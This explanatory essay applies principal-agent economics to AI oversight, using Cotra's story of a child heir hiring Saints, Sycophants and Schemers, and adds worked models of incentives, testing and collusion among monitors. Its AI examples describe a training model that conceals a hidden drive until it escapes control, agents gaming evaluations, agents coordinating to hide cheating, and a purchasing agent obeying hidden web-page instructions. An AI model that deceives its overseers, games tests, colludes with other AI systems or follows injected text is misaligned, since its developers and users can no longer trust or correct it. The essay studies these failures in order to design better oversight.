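# Supervising agents who know more than you and can collude: the principal-agent problem and the child heir

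## The child who inherits a company

The principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, who has different interests and knows things the principal cannot see. Shareholders are principals to a chief executive, as patients are to a surgeon and voters are to a minister. Bocconi FinTech Lab's *Agency Theory* reproduces a standard definition from Michael Jensen and William Meckling. Their 1976 definition describes an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people engage someone else to perform a service for them and give that person some authority over decisions. Giving up that authority creates the problem, but a principal who kept every decision would gain little from the agent's judgement.

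*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that an agent who knows more than the principal is a good employee if he shares her aims and reports truthfully. If he knows more and has different aims, the principal suffers an agency loss, the gap between what she gets and what she would get with full information. Several researchers have applied this analysis to artificial intelligence. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, proposed that economists' work on contracts that cannot cover every situation could guide AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

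Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, illustrated the problem with a story in *Why AI Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning* (2021). An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company from her parents and has no adult she can trust. She must hire someone to run the company, invest her wealth and manage her life as a parent would, including choosing her school and arranging her dentist visits. Because she is so rich, many people apply, with all sorts of motives. She must choose among them using a work trial or interview she designs herself, without seeing CVs or checking references.

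Cotra sorts the candidates into three kinds. Saints want to look after the child's long-term interests. Sycophants want to please her now, or to satisfy the letter of her instructions, whatever happens later. Schemers have plans of their own and want the job because it comes with her money and power. The list leaves some cases out. A reader commented under the essay that a well-meaning Saint might still misjudge what the child needs. But an eight-year-old couldn't tell even these three kinds apart.

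### Three ways to hire the wrong person

The heir can't reliably choose an applicant by asking each one for a plan and picking the explanation that makes the most sense, because she doesn't know which business strategies are good, only which ones sound good to her. A Sycophant with a terrible plan and a pleasant manner could win the job, carry out the plan faithfully and ruin the company. A Schemer could present any plan and drop it once she stopped checking.

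She could instead show the applicants how she would make each decision and pick the adult whose choices are closest to hers. But an adult who really does decide everything as an eight-year-old would is unlikely to keep a trillion-dollar company in business. The test also favors a Schemer, who can copy her choices until the contract is signed, over a Saint with business sense, whose choices would differ more from hers.

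Or she could give several adults temporary control and see who gets the best results. Cotra grants that nobody could seize the company during the trial, but the test still fails because the child learns about the results from the people she is testing. In a 2023 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Cotra gave the example of a company that has a bad quarter. The Saint explains this to the child as honestly as possible, while the Sycophants and Schemers hide their own losses and report profits. The child concludes that the liars are better at business and hires one of them. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that making a great deal of money is hard, and if fooling the child is easier, her test will tend to find people who fool her.

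By the time the heir is old enough to see her mistake, she may be penniless and unable to reverse it.

The economist Robin Hanson had already used a rich child to argue nearly the opposite. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) the child is twelve, perhaps a king or queen, and needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. Hanson suspected that the child does better, not worse, when the applicants are cleverer. He noted that economists' models of agency typically assume perfectly rational agents, yet the losses in them are still only modest. This is a good reason not to treat intelligence alone as the danger, but Cotra's heir is still at risk. In a more capable pool, both the Saints and the Schemers are more capable, and how she fares depends on whether she can tell them apart. The models also tend to assume that the principal fully understands what the agent might do, which an eight-year-old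 does not.

Hanson listed conditions that make agency problems harder, including actions hidden from the principal and from other agents, results that depend heavily on luck, and agents who coordinate easily. Coordination doesn't arise in Cotra's original story, where the heir hires one chief executive.

### The rest of the payroll

The heir needs more than one employee to run a trillion-dollar company. Suppose she has a finance chief who keeps the accounts, managers who run the factories, and an auditor who inspects their work and reports to her. Each understands the business better than she does, and they can talk to one another when she isn't there.

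The heir may not need to understand a factory if she can pay someone who does to look for faults in it. Cotra's essay asks whether AI systems could similarly keep each other in check. Optimists, in Cotra's account, think developers can reward one system for exposing another. A Sycophant wants approval, so it will expose a Schemer if doing so earns approval. On this view, the heir can manage without any Saints if she rewards the right reports. Pessimists expect most of the systems to be Schemers, who don't care about her approval and who gain more by cooperating than by informing on each other once they are collectively stronger than she is. Whether AI systems would collude is still disputed.

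The heir is the principal, and everyone on the payroll is an agent. Suppose the manager of the company's brake factory skips the safety tests on a batch of brakes to meet a production target, and the heir does not know. This is a case of information asymmetry, in which the agent knows something about the task, or about the agent's own actions or character, that the principal does not. Skipping the tests is a hidden action, conduct that the principal cannot observe, and economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. The manager may also have been prone to cutting corners long before the heir offered the job. That tendency is a hidden type, a trait such as a motive or a cost that the principal cannot observe, and the resulting problem is adverse selection.

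The distinction matters because hidden actions and hidden types need different remedies. Rauba and colleagues recommend better monitoring or rewards tied to results for hidden actions, and better screening for hidden types. If the heir inspects the brakes every week, the manager may stop skipping tests but still be the kind of person who will skip something else.

The auditor is a monitor, an agent who checks other agents and reports to the principal. The auditor is useful, but is also one more person whose motives and conduct the heir cannot see. Suppose the auditor finds that the test records are missing, and the manager offers to support the auditor's promotion if the report leaves this out. The offer is a side payment, which is anything of value that one agent gives another in return for silence or a false report. If the auditor accepts, the two are colluding, which means they are coordinating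 to serve themselves against the principal's instructions or interests. Agents can collude without a bribe or a meeting. For example, the finance chief might overlook the brakes because the factory managers have always overlooked the finance chief's overly optimistic forecasts, even if no one has ever mentioned it. In both cases, the heir receives the same clean audit she would receive from an honest factory.

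### The heir as an AI developer

In Cotra's essay, the child stands for the people who train a powerful deep learning model, a program that improves at a task through many small adjustments to its internal connections. Hiring stands for training, which in effect searches a vast range of possible programs for one that scores well. The trainers judge candidates mostly by outward behaviour because they understand little of how they work inside. A capable model may be able to pass any test the trainers design, much as an adult can get through a child's interview.

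All three kinds of applicant have counterparts among AI models. A Sycophant could be a model that gives financial advice and earns approval when its customers make money. It might put them into Ponzi schemes, because the reported returns look superb. Cotra's example of a Schemer is a model that designs drugs. Early in training, understanding chemistry and physics better nearly always leads to better drugs, so the model develops a drive to understand those subjects instead of the drive to help patients that its trainers wanted. Later it learns enough about the world to recognise that it is a model in training and that its trainers would remove this drive if they noticed it. From then on it behaves exactly as a Saint would, until it is out of their control.

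The economists' terms apply imperfectly to models, since nobody signs a contract with one. Rauba and colleagues suggest treating public release as the moment of hiring. A motive that a model conceals before release is then a hidden type, and what it does unobserved afterwards is a hidden action.

Rauba and colleagues also explain why supervisors cannot look at everything. An AI agent works from documents and tool results that its supervisor has not read. Its internal numbers are available but very hard to interpret, and the reasoning it writes down may not match the computation that produced its answer. Checking every step could take a person longer than doing the task. A supervising AI reads faster, but its subordinates together produce more text than it can hold at once. Some may object that better technology will make everything visible. Rauba and colleagues reply that there would be little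 reason to delegate if observation took no time or effort. This goes too far, because people also delegate when they lack a skill. An heir who could watch the whole factory on camera would still not know how to test a brake.

AI developers plan to rely heavily on such employees. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI systems a growing part in making other AI systems safe. Systems with aims of their own would have reason to do this work badly, along with work on defences against cyberattacks or engineered diseases. Checking everything they produce would slow the work to the pace of the checking, but checking less would give them the power to do damage. The heir faces the same choice with her auditor. Coordination among the staff has a real precedent, since AI agents at OpenAI coordinated and hid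 cheating in July 2026.

### Where the comparison is weak

The story is too hopeful in one respect, because the child will grow up. If she can keep the company going for ten years, she will be able to read the accounts herself, and employees who expect that have some reason to behave. People who supervise AI systems have no comparable date to wait for, and the systems keep becoming more capable.

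In another respect the analogy is too bleak, at least for a real child. Cotra's heir has no trusted adult, but courts, guardianship law and the police would still protect a real one, and a finance chief who robbed her would risk prison. Nobody can imprison a model, but its developers can shut it down or retrain it, which may be a stronger sanction than any court's, though they must first discover the offence.

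The largest difference is that developers shape the motives of the models they train, while the heir has to hire adults whose motives are already formed. Cotra called this the main disanalogy in the 2023 interview, because training starts with a random model and changes it gradually, so people who understood the process well enough might steer it away from deceptive models altogether. A commenter on the original essay had already said that developers in effect raise the adults they hire and could step in while those adults are still children.

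How reassuring this is depends on how lessons learned early in training carry over. Cotra described one camp that holds that if trainers reward deception even once in 10,000 times, they give an advantage to models that exploit such slips. Another camp compares training to raising a child, who may get away with stealing the occasional sweet but still learns the general lesson not to go behind people's backs. Cotra leaned towards the first, more worried view, giving the example of a model that cheats on the tests of its computer code and also doctors some financial records. The trainers notice and penalise the cheating on the tests, but they miss the subtler deception in the records and so reward it. The model may become somewhat more averse to deception in general, but also better at the kinds people miss. Cotra said in 2023 that few experiments had addressed the question.

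Developers can also test and copy their agents in ways that no employer can. They can run one model through thousands of staged situations and reward one copy for finding flaws in a plan that another copy wrote. But copies are correlated agents, likely to make the same choice in the same situation, so an auditor copied from the manager may share any inclination the manager has to keep quiet.

A more basic objection is that the story makes AI systems too human. Cotra reports that some optimists expect advanced models to behave more like tools or creatures of habit, with no long-term aims to conceal. Rauba and colleagues answer a related objection, that real agents are not the rational maximisers of economic theory, by noting that developers explicitly train AI systems to optimise an objective. But a system can do well in training without adopting the objective its trainers intended. Cotra's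 example is an image classifier that is trained only on red objects of one shape and learns to recognise the colour. Wiblin made the narrower point that hardly any human being lives solely for an employer's praise. A real heir would therefore mostly be choosing between Saints and Schemers, since the pure Sycophant is a product of training.

Retraining, like a lawsuit, helps only a principal who finds out that something has gone wrong. Whether the heir finds out depends on what she can observe herself, in the accounts or on the factory floor, and on whether anyone inside the company will tell her the rest when they may gain more by staying silent. It also depends on whether she can judge who is right when the auditor says the brakes are unsafe and the manager, with charts, says they are fine.

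## Theory: one employee whose work cannot be seen

Suppose the heir has hired one employee to run one project. She cannot watch him work and learns only whether the project succeeded. Such an arrangement has what Jensen and Meckling (1976) called agency costs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) lists among these the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on "bonding" (commitments that limit what he can do and so reassure her), and a residual loss, which is the agency loss that remains after both.

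Economists use a hidden-action model to work out how large the costs are. In *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979), the principal offers the agent a contract that ties his pay to the result. If he accepts, he chooses how hard to work, which she cannot see. The result depends on both his effort and luck. She looks for the contract that leaves her the most, subject to two conditions. The agent must do at least as well by accepting as he would elsewhere, and at least as well by working as hard as she wants as by taking any other action open to him. Both sides know every action he could take and the odds of each result under each action.

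### A bonus and a rent

Suppose the project is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if the employee works and 0.4 if he idles. Working costs him 10, idling costs him nothing, and he has no better offer. Neither he nor the heir minds risk. He has no savings, so his pay cannot fall below zero.

If the heir could see him working, she would pay him 10 for it and keep 80 − 10 = 70. Because she sees only the result, she offers a bonus *b* for success. Working brings him 0.8*b* − 10 on average and idling brings him 0.4*b*, so he works only if *b* is at least 25. His expected pay is then 0.8 × 25 = 20. Half of that covers the cost of his work. The other 10 is an agency rent, which is what an agent earns above that cost because the principal cannot observe everything. The heir keeps 60 instead of 70, so her agency loss is also 10.

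Competition for the job does not remove this rent. An applicant who offered to do it for a bonus of 15 would gain 2 by working and 6 by idling, so the heir should expect him to idle.

A fine for failure would remove it. If she paid him 15 for success and charged him 10 for failure, his pay would still differ by 25 between the two outcomes, but his expected pay would fall to 12 − 2 = 10. Alternatively, she could sell him the project for 70 and let him keep whatever it earned. Harris and Raviv (1979) proved more generally that a principal gains nothing by monitoring an agent who does not mind risk. Their result assumes that the agent can bear the losses, which an employee without savings can't do.

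In Holmström's 1979 paper, the loss comes instead from the employee's dislike of risk. Pay that depends on luck is worth less to him than a salary with the same average, so the heir must add a premium. The textbook chapter *Moral Hazard* shows that if the premium is large enough, she does better to let him idle or not to hire him. *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability* (Martimort, Poudou and Thomas, 2025) studies a seller who cannot be fined and whose effort and costs are both hidden. It finds that the best contract always mixes features of the remedies for each problem, so an heir facing both problems cannot simply screen for hidden types and then pay for results.

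### When a failure can pass as a success

So far the heir has been able to tell success from failure. Now suppose a failed project passes as a success with probability *q*. An employee who works reports success with probability 0.8 + 0.2*q*, and one who idles reports it with probability 0.4 + 0.6*q*. The gap between these probabilities shrinks from 0.4 to 0.4(1 − *q*), so the bonus has to rise from 25 to 25/(1 − *q*). The heir also pays the bonus more often, sometimes for projects that earned her nothing.

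| Chance that a failure passes (*q*) | Bonus needed | Expected pay | Agency rent | Heir keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 31.25 | 26.25 | 16.25 | 53.75 |
| 0.4 | 41.67 | 36.67 | 26.67 | 43.33 |
| 4/9 | 45 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 45 | 35 | 35 |

Once *q* exceeds 4/9, the heir does better to pay nothing. The employee then idles, the project succeeds four times in ten, and she keeps 40 on average. His rent rises with his chances of passing off a failure until it reaches 30, then drops to zero. An employee in that position would gain by making his failures easier to detect, which is why agents sometimes pay to bond themselves.

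The heir can count on keeping at least 40 only if she knows *q*. Suppose she believes that no failure can be passed off as a success and offers 25, when in fact half of them can. The employee then gets 12.5 from working and 17.5 from idling, so he idles. She keeps 40 − 17.5 = 22.5, while 70% of the reports show success.

### Evidence about the work

The heir needs evidence that distinguishes working from idling. Let *L* be the probability of the evidence on which she pays him if he works, divided by its probability if he idles. The smallest expected pay that makes him work is then 10 × *L*/(*L* − 1). When success is the only evidence, *L* is 0.8/0.4 = 2 and her expected payment is 20. As failures become easier to pass off as successes, *L* falls towards 1 and the expected pay needed to make him work grows without limit.

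Suppose she can also look at the project's test logs. Whether or not the project succeeds, the logs are complete nine times in ten if he works and five times in ten if he idles. This is weak evidence, but if she pays only when the project succeeds and the logs are complete, *L* rises to 0.72/0.20 = 3.6. Expected pay drops to about 13.8, and she keeps about 66.2.

Holmström and Steven Shavell each published the general rule, called the informativeness principle, in 1979. An additional signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about what the agent did beyond what the result already reveals. A signal *y* is worthless when the joint probability of result *x* and signal *y*, given action *a*, splits into *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*, *a*), because *y* then adds no information about *a* once *x* is known. However noisy a signal is, it has value if it carries some of this information.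 Even casual supervision can leave both sides better off, and so can checks made at random or only after a bad result.

*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's 2016 Nobel lecture in economics, illustrates the rule with insurance. If locking the door makes a burglary less likely but does not affect how much a burglar takes, the insurer should charge a fixed deductible after any burglary and cover the rest, because the size of the loss adds no evidence about whether the door was locked beyond the burglary itself. The rule can also justify judging a manager partly by other firms' results, which he does not control, because they show how much of his own result was luck.

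The principle has limits that matter to the heir. It assumes that the signal is free and does not establish how much the signal is worth. In its exact form, it also applies only to an employee who dislikes risk. If the employee does not mind risk but cannot be fined, a signal helps only if, combined with some result, it is stronger evidence of work than success alone.

If her signal were accurate enough, the heir would not need fines. If she inspected one project in ten and paid 100 whenever she found the employee working, his expected pay would be 10 and his rent would disappear. But she would have to be able to recognise work when she saw it, or rely on a monitor who could.

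### Paying for what the heir can count

The employee in the example has one task, but most jobs have several. In 1991 Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that this changes what a good contract looks like. The lecture illustrates this with a salesperson who affects both the quantity sold, which the firm measures perfectly, and the firm's reputation, which it measures badly. If spending time on one task makes it harder to spend time on the other, a commission on sales draws effort away from reputation. The firm can protect its reputation by paying for it directly, even with a poor measure, or by paying less for sales.

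In the extreme case, the salesperson divides their time between the two tasks, and the firm cannot do without reputation but cannot measure it at all. The best commission on sales is then zero, even though the firm can count sales exactly. The salesperson still does some work if they find a moderate amount of it agreeable.

A related problem arises when the employee can raise the measure without doing useful work. Suppose a factory manager can raise reported output by real work or by padding the figures, and each costs him half the square of the effort he puts in. The heir values only the real work. If she pays a commission at rate *α* on reported output, he puts effort *α* into each. The value created, less the cost of both activities, is *α* − *α*², which is largest when *α* is one half. At a rate of 1, which would be ideal if padding were impossible, the cost of the padding cancels the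 gain from the real work.

Holmström's lecture gives two cases of strong incentives going wrong. Wells Fargo, an American bank, measured its branch managers' sales daily and tightened the targets, and some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, where schools were under pressure to raise test scores, investigators found cheating on the 2009 tests at 44 of 56 schools and held 178 teachers and principals responsible for correcting pupils' answers. Holmström chose these cases to illustrate a theory, so they cannot show how often strong incentives go wrong. But they fit his broader observation that firms pay most employees a fixed wage and control their work through job design and rules.

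A generous bonus for brakes shipped may therefore be worse for the heir than no bonus, because the employee can earn it by taking hours away from safety tests. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes the same distortion in an AI agent that divides a fixed computing capacity between useful services and an unauthorised task that raises a score it values. The paper's example is a coding agent that spends capacity on passing performance evaluations without delivering the software. Cotra's Sycophant similarly works to win the heir's approval rather than to serve the heir's interests.

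### Are the losses bounded?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had sketched a future in which this distortion spreads through a whole society. Machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, such as profit or a low number of complaints, than goals they understand only vaguely. In this future, advisers manipulate investors who want to do good into believing they have done it. Hanson's post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* replied to this sketch. Hanson found it easy to believe that agency losses and rents grow roughly in proportion to the activity, so people who get twice as much done through agents lose about twice as much to them. But AI that made people worse off overall would be a far larger failure, and he argued that anyone who predicts it should carry the burden of proof because he knew of nothing in the research to support it.

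The worked example gives Hanson some support, since the heir can end up far better off with an employee who is better at both the work and the cheating. Suppose a more capable employee doubles the value of a success to 200 but also hides four in ten failures from the heir. His rent rises from 10 to about 27, but she keeps about 123 instead of 60.

Christiano answered in the comments on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, that economists would usually model greater intelligence as better information, and that models with perfectly rational agents also assume perfectly rational principals. Hanson replied that only particular kinds of information cause agency failures, such as information about an agent's ability and effort, and that there is no obvious reason why smarter agents would have more of that information. He added that models with less rational principals exist and do not show huge extra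 rents.

Hanson is right that general knowledge does the heir no harm. But knowing which failures she will miss is the harmful kind of information about effort, because it determines *q*. An employee who understands her better than she understands the project is likely to have more of it. Another commenter on the post pointed out that a rational principal never does worse by delegating than by doing the work herself, because she would foresee the loss and decline to delegate. Standard models therefore cannot produce the outcome that worries Christiano, whether or not it could happen.

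In 2020 the researchers Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the economic literature at length and spoke with several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Small changes in the models' assumptions also often changed their results. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the literature doesn't contradict Christiano but provides little information about the danger. Their search does weaken Hanson's appeal to what economists have not found, since hardly any had looked.

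They also asked Christiano, who did not expect unusually high rents. In his account, AI systems earn ordinary rents, accumulate influence, and do most of the damage later by using it. A model of rents covers what an employee takes from the heir but not what he does with the money. Christiano had raised a related worry with Hanson, using the example of the young monarch. When a neighbouring king acquires much smarter advisers, the child has to defer more and more to her own advisers to keep up, so declining to delegate is no longer safe.

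Most models assume that the principal knows all the agent's options, but this matters less if the heir can trust the result. In his lecture, Holmström praises a 2015 paper by Gabriel Carroll for finding contracts that guarantee the principal a minimum payoff in a largely unknown environment. In the example, a bonus of 25 provides such a guarantee. The employee can always gain 10 by working honestly, so any secret alternative he prefers must earn him at least 10 in bonuses. It must therefore succeed at least 40 per cent of the time, which leaves the heir at least 0.4 × 75 = 30.

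The guarantee fails if he can do harm that does not show in the result. Suppose he can skip the safety tests at no cost to himself. The project then always looks like a success, but one time in ten it leaves the company with a liability of 1,000. He prefers this because it brings him 25, while honest work brings him 10. The heir expects to keep 60, but on average she loses 25.

Institutions can limit this harm, and Stuart Armstrong's reply to Hanson, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, argued that Hanson took them for granted. Economists mostly study settings where courts punish gross betrayal. Child monarchs had less protection. Edward V of England's protector deposed and probably killed him, and the ten-year-old king Athitayawong of Ayutthaya lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. A commenter objected that these cases were selected, and that the useful comparison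 is whether advisers depose child monarchs more often than adult ones. Without those rates, the examples show that the loss can be total, but not that a wider gap in ability makes it more likely.

### Agents with no interests of their own

The employee idles because he dislikes work. An AI system may have no such preference, but several works from 2026 argue that the problem remains. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that an agent with exactly the principal's incentives can still act against her wishes if the two have different information. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds more mundane causes, such as a stale memory or a badly translated instruction. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) studies shopping assistants that may recommend more expensive goods to richer users, and it does not assume that the assistants have intentions.

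Darapaneni and colleagues set out the argument most fully. Nobody can write down an objective completely, so an agent told to resolve customers' complaints quickly may close them unresolved. Problems also arise because the principal cannot see everything in the material the agent reads or in its reasoning. In their example, a purchasing agent is allowed to place orders of up to 50,000 rupees, and one vendor's web page contains hidden advice to treat a rival as unavailable. The agent follows the advice and overpays by a fifth on forty orders before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would probably have placed one bad order.

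Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that incentive pay, the usual remedy for managers, does not work here, which leaves monitoring and built-in limits. They offer a simple model of how much to monitor. Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and *β* the rate at which errors spread. The share of actions to leave unreviewed that minimises total cost is (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*). If the harm is 80 per cent of the review cost and *β* is 1.5, that share is only about 8 per cent, and if the harm exceeds the review cost it is zero. As the book says, nobody has measured these quantities in a real deployment, so the formula can help supervisors think about how much to review but cannot yet give them a figure.

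The claim about incentives holds for a finished system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that such a system faces no real consequences for breaking an organisation's standards. The claim is too strong for a system still in training, because the developers' scores shape what the system does, much as a commission shapes what a salesperson does. The multitask result also applies during training. When trainers reward what they can check, they strengthen whatever behaviour raises the score.

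### Hiding which task is the test

A principal who can neither fine an agent nor pay it can still decide whether to use it. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, ask what she can achieve with tests alone. In their model, the AI system is either aligned, wanting what she wants, or misaligned. She gains *G* if the system behaves well on the real task and loses 1 if it behaves badly. A misaligned system gains *R* from behaving badly on that task and loses 1 from behaving well. If she never deploys the system, both get zero.

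If the system can tell a test from the real task, the test is useless, because a misaligned system can behave well in the test and badly in the real task, like Cotra's Schemer. So the principal makes the two look identical and erases the system's memory between them, which she can do with software by running fresh copies. A misaligned system then risks being exposed by a test if it behaves badly and missing its one real opportunity if it behaves well. Because it cannot tell the occasions apart, it has to behave well with the same probability in all of them.

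This helps her in two ways. Repeated tests expose misaligned systems, since one that behaves well three times in four has only about a 6 per cent chance of passing ten tests in a row. The uncertainty also forces any that pass to behave well some of the time on the real task. To be deployed, a misaligned system will accept behaving well with a probability of at most *R*/(*R* + 1). If *R* is 3 and *G* is 2, that limit is three quarters, and the principal can gain 1.25 on average even from a system she knows to be misaligned. If *R* is at most 1/*G*, she cannot profit from deploying such a system and should use the tests only to weed it out.

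Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests expose misaligned systems almost perfectly, even when the system picks up imperfect clues about whether it is being tested or deployed. To discipline a misaligned system as much as possible, the principal must also commit in advance to a rule for deployment and keep to it. If she cannot erase the system's memory, she can randomize the number of tests instead, but those tests are useless to her without such a commitment.

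The model also requires the heir to recognise bad behaviour after it happens. That is reasonable for a developer who plants a known flaw in code and checks whether the system reports it. The heir could plant a faulty brake in the same way, but she would need someone to make the fault and tell her whether the employee had found it.

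## Theory: when the monitor can collude with the monitored

The heir needs a monitor to plant a faulty brake and check whether the employee found it, and the employee can try to persuade the monitor to collude. Economists mostly ignored this possibility until the 1980s. They treated monitors as a "third arm" of the principal, as *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) puts it.

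Jean Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, gave the monitor interests of their own. Tirole's hierarchy has three tiers: a principal, a supervisor who only gathers information, and an agent who does the productive work. A manager, a foreman and a worker are one example. Tirole's 1986 version became the standard model. Von Negenborn and Pollrich (2018), in *Sweet Lemons*, note that the evidence in this model is hard, meaning that the supervisor can hide evidence but not forge it.

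### What a corruptible monitor is worth

Suppose a job costs the employee either 10 or 20, with equal probability, and only he knows which. The job is worth 40 to the heir. If she offered 10, he would refuse half the time, so she does better to always pay 20, even though he keeps an extra 10 when the job costs him only 10.

The heir now hires a monitor, who finds proof of the low cost in 60% of low-cost jobs, or 30% of all jobs. When she has proof, the heir pays 10 instead of 20. An honest monitor therefore saves her an average of 3 per job, before the monitor's wages.

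The employee would give up to 10 to bury the proof. The monitor may receive less than the employee gives up, because keeping the deal secret costs money and a favour is often worth less to the person who receives it than to the person who grants it. If a share *k* reaches the monitor, the monitor can earn up to 10*k* by staying silent, so the heir must pay at least 10*k* for each piece of proof. She pays this on 30% of jobs, so her average saving per job falls from 3 to 3(1 − *k*). If *k* is 0.8, she pays 8 each time to save 10, and keeps 0.6 per job. If *k* is 1, she keeps nothing, because the employee's whole rent goes to the monitor as a reward.

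The monitor's wage comes out of what is left. An honest monitor is well worth hiring at a wage of 1 per job, but one who needs a reward of 8 costs more than they save. The heir therefore gains from anything that makes favours harder to pass along. Tirole expected organisations to respond by relying on impersonal rules, which leave supervisors less discretion to trade for favours.

Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, found that punishing the employee more harshly can make collusion more expensive to prevent, because it raises the bribe he may offer. If a report that the cost is low also damaged the employee's reputation by 5, he would pay up to 15 to stop it. With *k* at 0.8, the heir would have to offer the monitor 12 for proof that saves her 10.

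All this assumes that nobody can forge the proof. Tirole's 1985 paper drops that assumption in an example where a production engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces and can understate how many there are. The principal sees only that the pieces arrived. Whatever rewards she sets, the engineer and the worker can submit the report that pays them most and split the money, so the engineer is useless to her at any wage. The engineer becomes useful again if the principal later sees some sign of the true quality and ties the engineer's pay to it. The heir could do this with brake failures on the road, though drivers could be hurt in those failures.

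Kofman and Lawarrée point out that a monitor who can forge evidence alone could also frame or blackmail the employee, and a generous reward for reporting bad news would make this more tempting. They exclude the problem from their model by assuming that the monitor can falsify a report only with the employee's help.

### When to leave a bribe alone

Some monitors would refuse a bribe even if the heir did not reward them for it. She cannot tell which ones, so to prevent bribery she has to reward them all. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, weigh the cost of these rewards against the loss from letting the dishonest monitors take bribes.

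In the example, suppose a share *h* of monitors is honest. If the heir offers no reward, these monitors still report and the rest do not, so she saves 3*h* per job. If she pays everyone enough to report, she saves 3(1 − *k*). She should therefore tolerate the bribes whenever *h* exceeds 1 − *k*, which with *k* at 0.8 means whenever more than one monitor in five is honest.

Rewards also fail if the employee can frighten the monitor. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) study an agent who threatens to retaliate against likely informers. If the heir acts on every report and never otherwise, the agent can infer from her action who talked. She can protect the monitor by making her actions depend less closely on reports, for example by sometimes inspecting a factory that nobody has complained about and sometimes leaving a complaint unanswered for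 a while. The drawbacks are wasted inspections and slower responses.

### Checking the checker

An outside auditor who never colludes can replace the reward. Suppose such an auditor costs 10 per visit and always finds buried proof, and a monitor caught burying it loses a job worth 32. The heir sends the auditor to one in five jobs where the monitor reports no proof. The employee now gains 10 from buried proof only four times in five, so he will pay at most 8 to have it buried, of which 6.4 reaches the monitor when *k* is 0.8. The monitor's expected loss is a fifth of 32, also 6.4, so the bribe no longer pays. The auditor visits 14% of all jobs, at an average cost of 1.4 per job. The heir keeps 1.6 of the 3 she would save with an honest monitor, compared with 0.6 when she relies on rewards.

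Kofman and Lawarree found in their 1993 model that random outside audits of this kind can be part of the best contract. If the scheme works, the audits never find anything, but the heir must keep sending the auditor anyway. She must also find an auditor nobody can bribe, and field experiments with human auditors have tested how much formal independence helps with this.

If she can't find one, she can set two corruptible monitors against each other. In Kofman and Lawarrée's scheme, both inspect the same job and report at the same time. If only one produces the proof, that monitor earns a reward and the other suffers a penalty. The employee has 10 to spend, so he can offer each of them at most 5. With the reward and the penalty both set at 6, each monitor does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. If the other is truthful, a monitor gets 5 − 6 = −1 for lying and 0 for telling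 the truth. If the other lies, a monitor gets 5 for lying and 6 for telling the truth. Because both tell the truth, the heir never has to pay the reward. The scheme works even if each monitor receives the full bribe. But she pays two wages, and the monitors must not talk to each other. Kofman and Lawarrée add that collusion becomes more likely if the same people play the game repeatedly.

Sending the second monitor only some of the time would save the heir money, but it fails to deter collusion, even with a heavier penalty to compensate. If neither monitor knows who went first and both expect everyone to take the bribe, nobody exposes anybody. No one then expects to be penalized, so the size of the penalty has no effect.

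Kofman and Lawarrée solve this by having the principal sometimes tell the second monitor that another has already visited. The employee doesn't know whether she has done so. A monitor who is told this can infer that the earlier visitor took a bribe, since an honest report would have ended the matter. That monitor is sure to earn a reward for telling the truth, and the employee, who has already paid one bribe, cannot afford to match it. With 10 at stake, the conditions in their paper hold if the heir sends a second monitor half the time, tells that monitor about the first visit half the time, and sets the reward at 9 and the penalty at 22.

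She could also place an overseer above the monitor, and another above that. Landa and Le Bihan (2015), in *Oversight and Hierarchies*, model such a chain under a principal who, like the heir, cannot learn about the work herself. Each overseer decides whether to pay for an investigation and then keeps or fires the person below. A single overseer does little for the principal. Two or more can get more effort out of the agent, but only if they decide whether to investigate before they learn how the work turned out. Overseers who already know the outcome do not investigate. They keep a subordinate after a success and fire one after a failure, which the principal could have done without them. The model leaves out collusion, so it supports a longer chain as a remedy for lazy overseers but not for corrupt ones.

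### Keeping colluders in the dark

Bribes, like other bargains, often fail when one side does not know what the other will accept. Martimort and Laffont (1997) built this into the theory in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* by studying agents who can talk and make side deals but remain uncertain about one another. Ortner and Chassang (2017) showed in *Making Corruption Harder* that a principal can create this uncertainty by randomly varying the monitor's pay and keeping it secret from the agent.

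Suppose the brake manager gains 5 by skipping the safety tests and loses 10 if the monitor reports it. The monitor risks losing wages if the heir later discovers a false report. If this risk costs the monitor 2 on average and the manager knows it, the manager offers slightly more than 2. The monitor accepts, and the manager keeps nearly 3. To deter the manager, the heir must raise the monitor's expected loss to 5.

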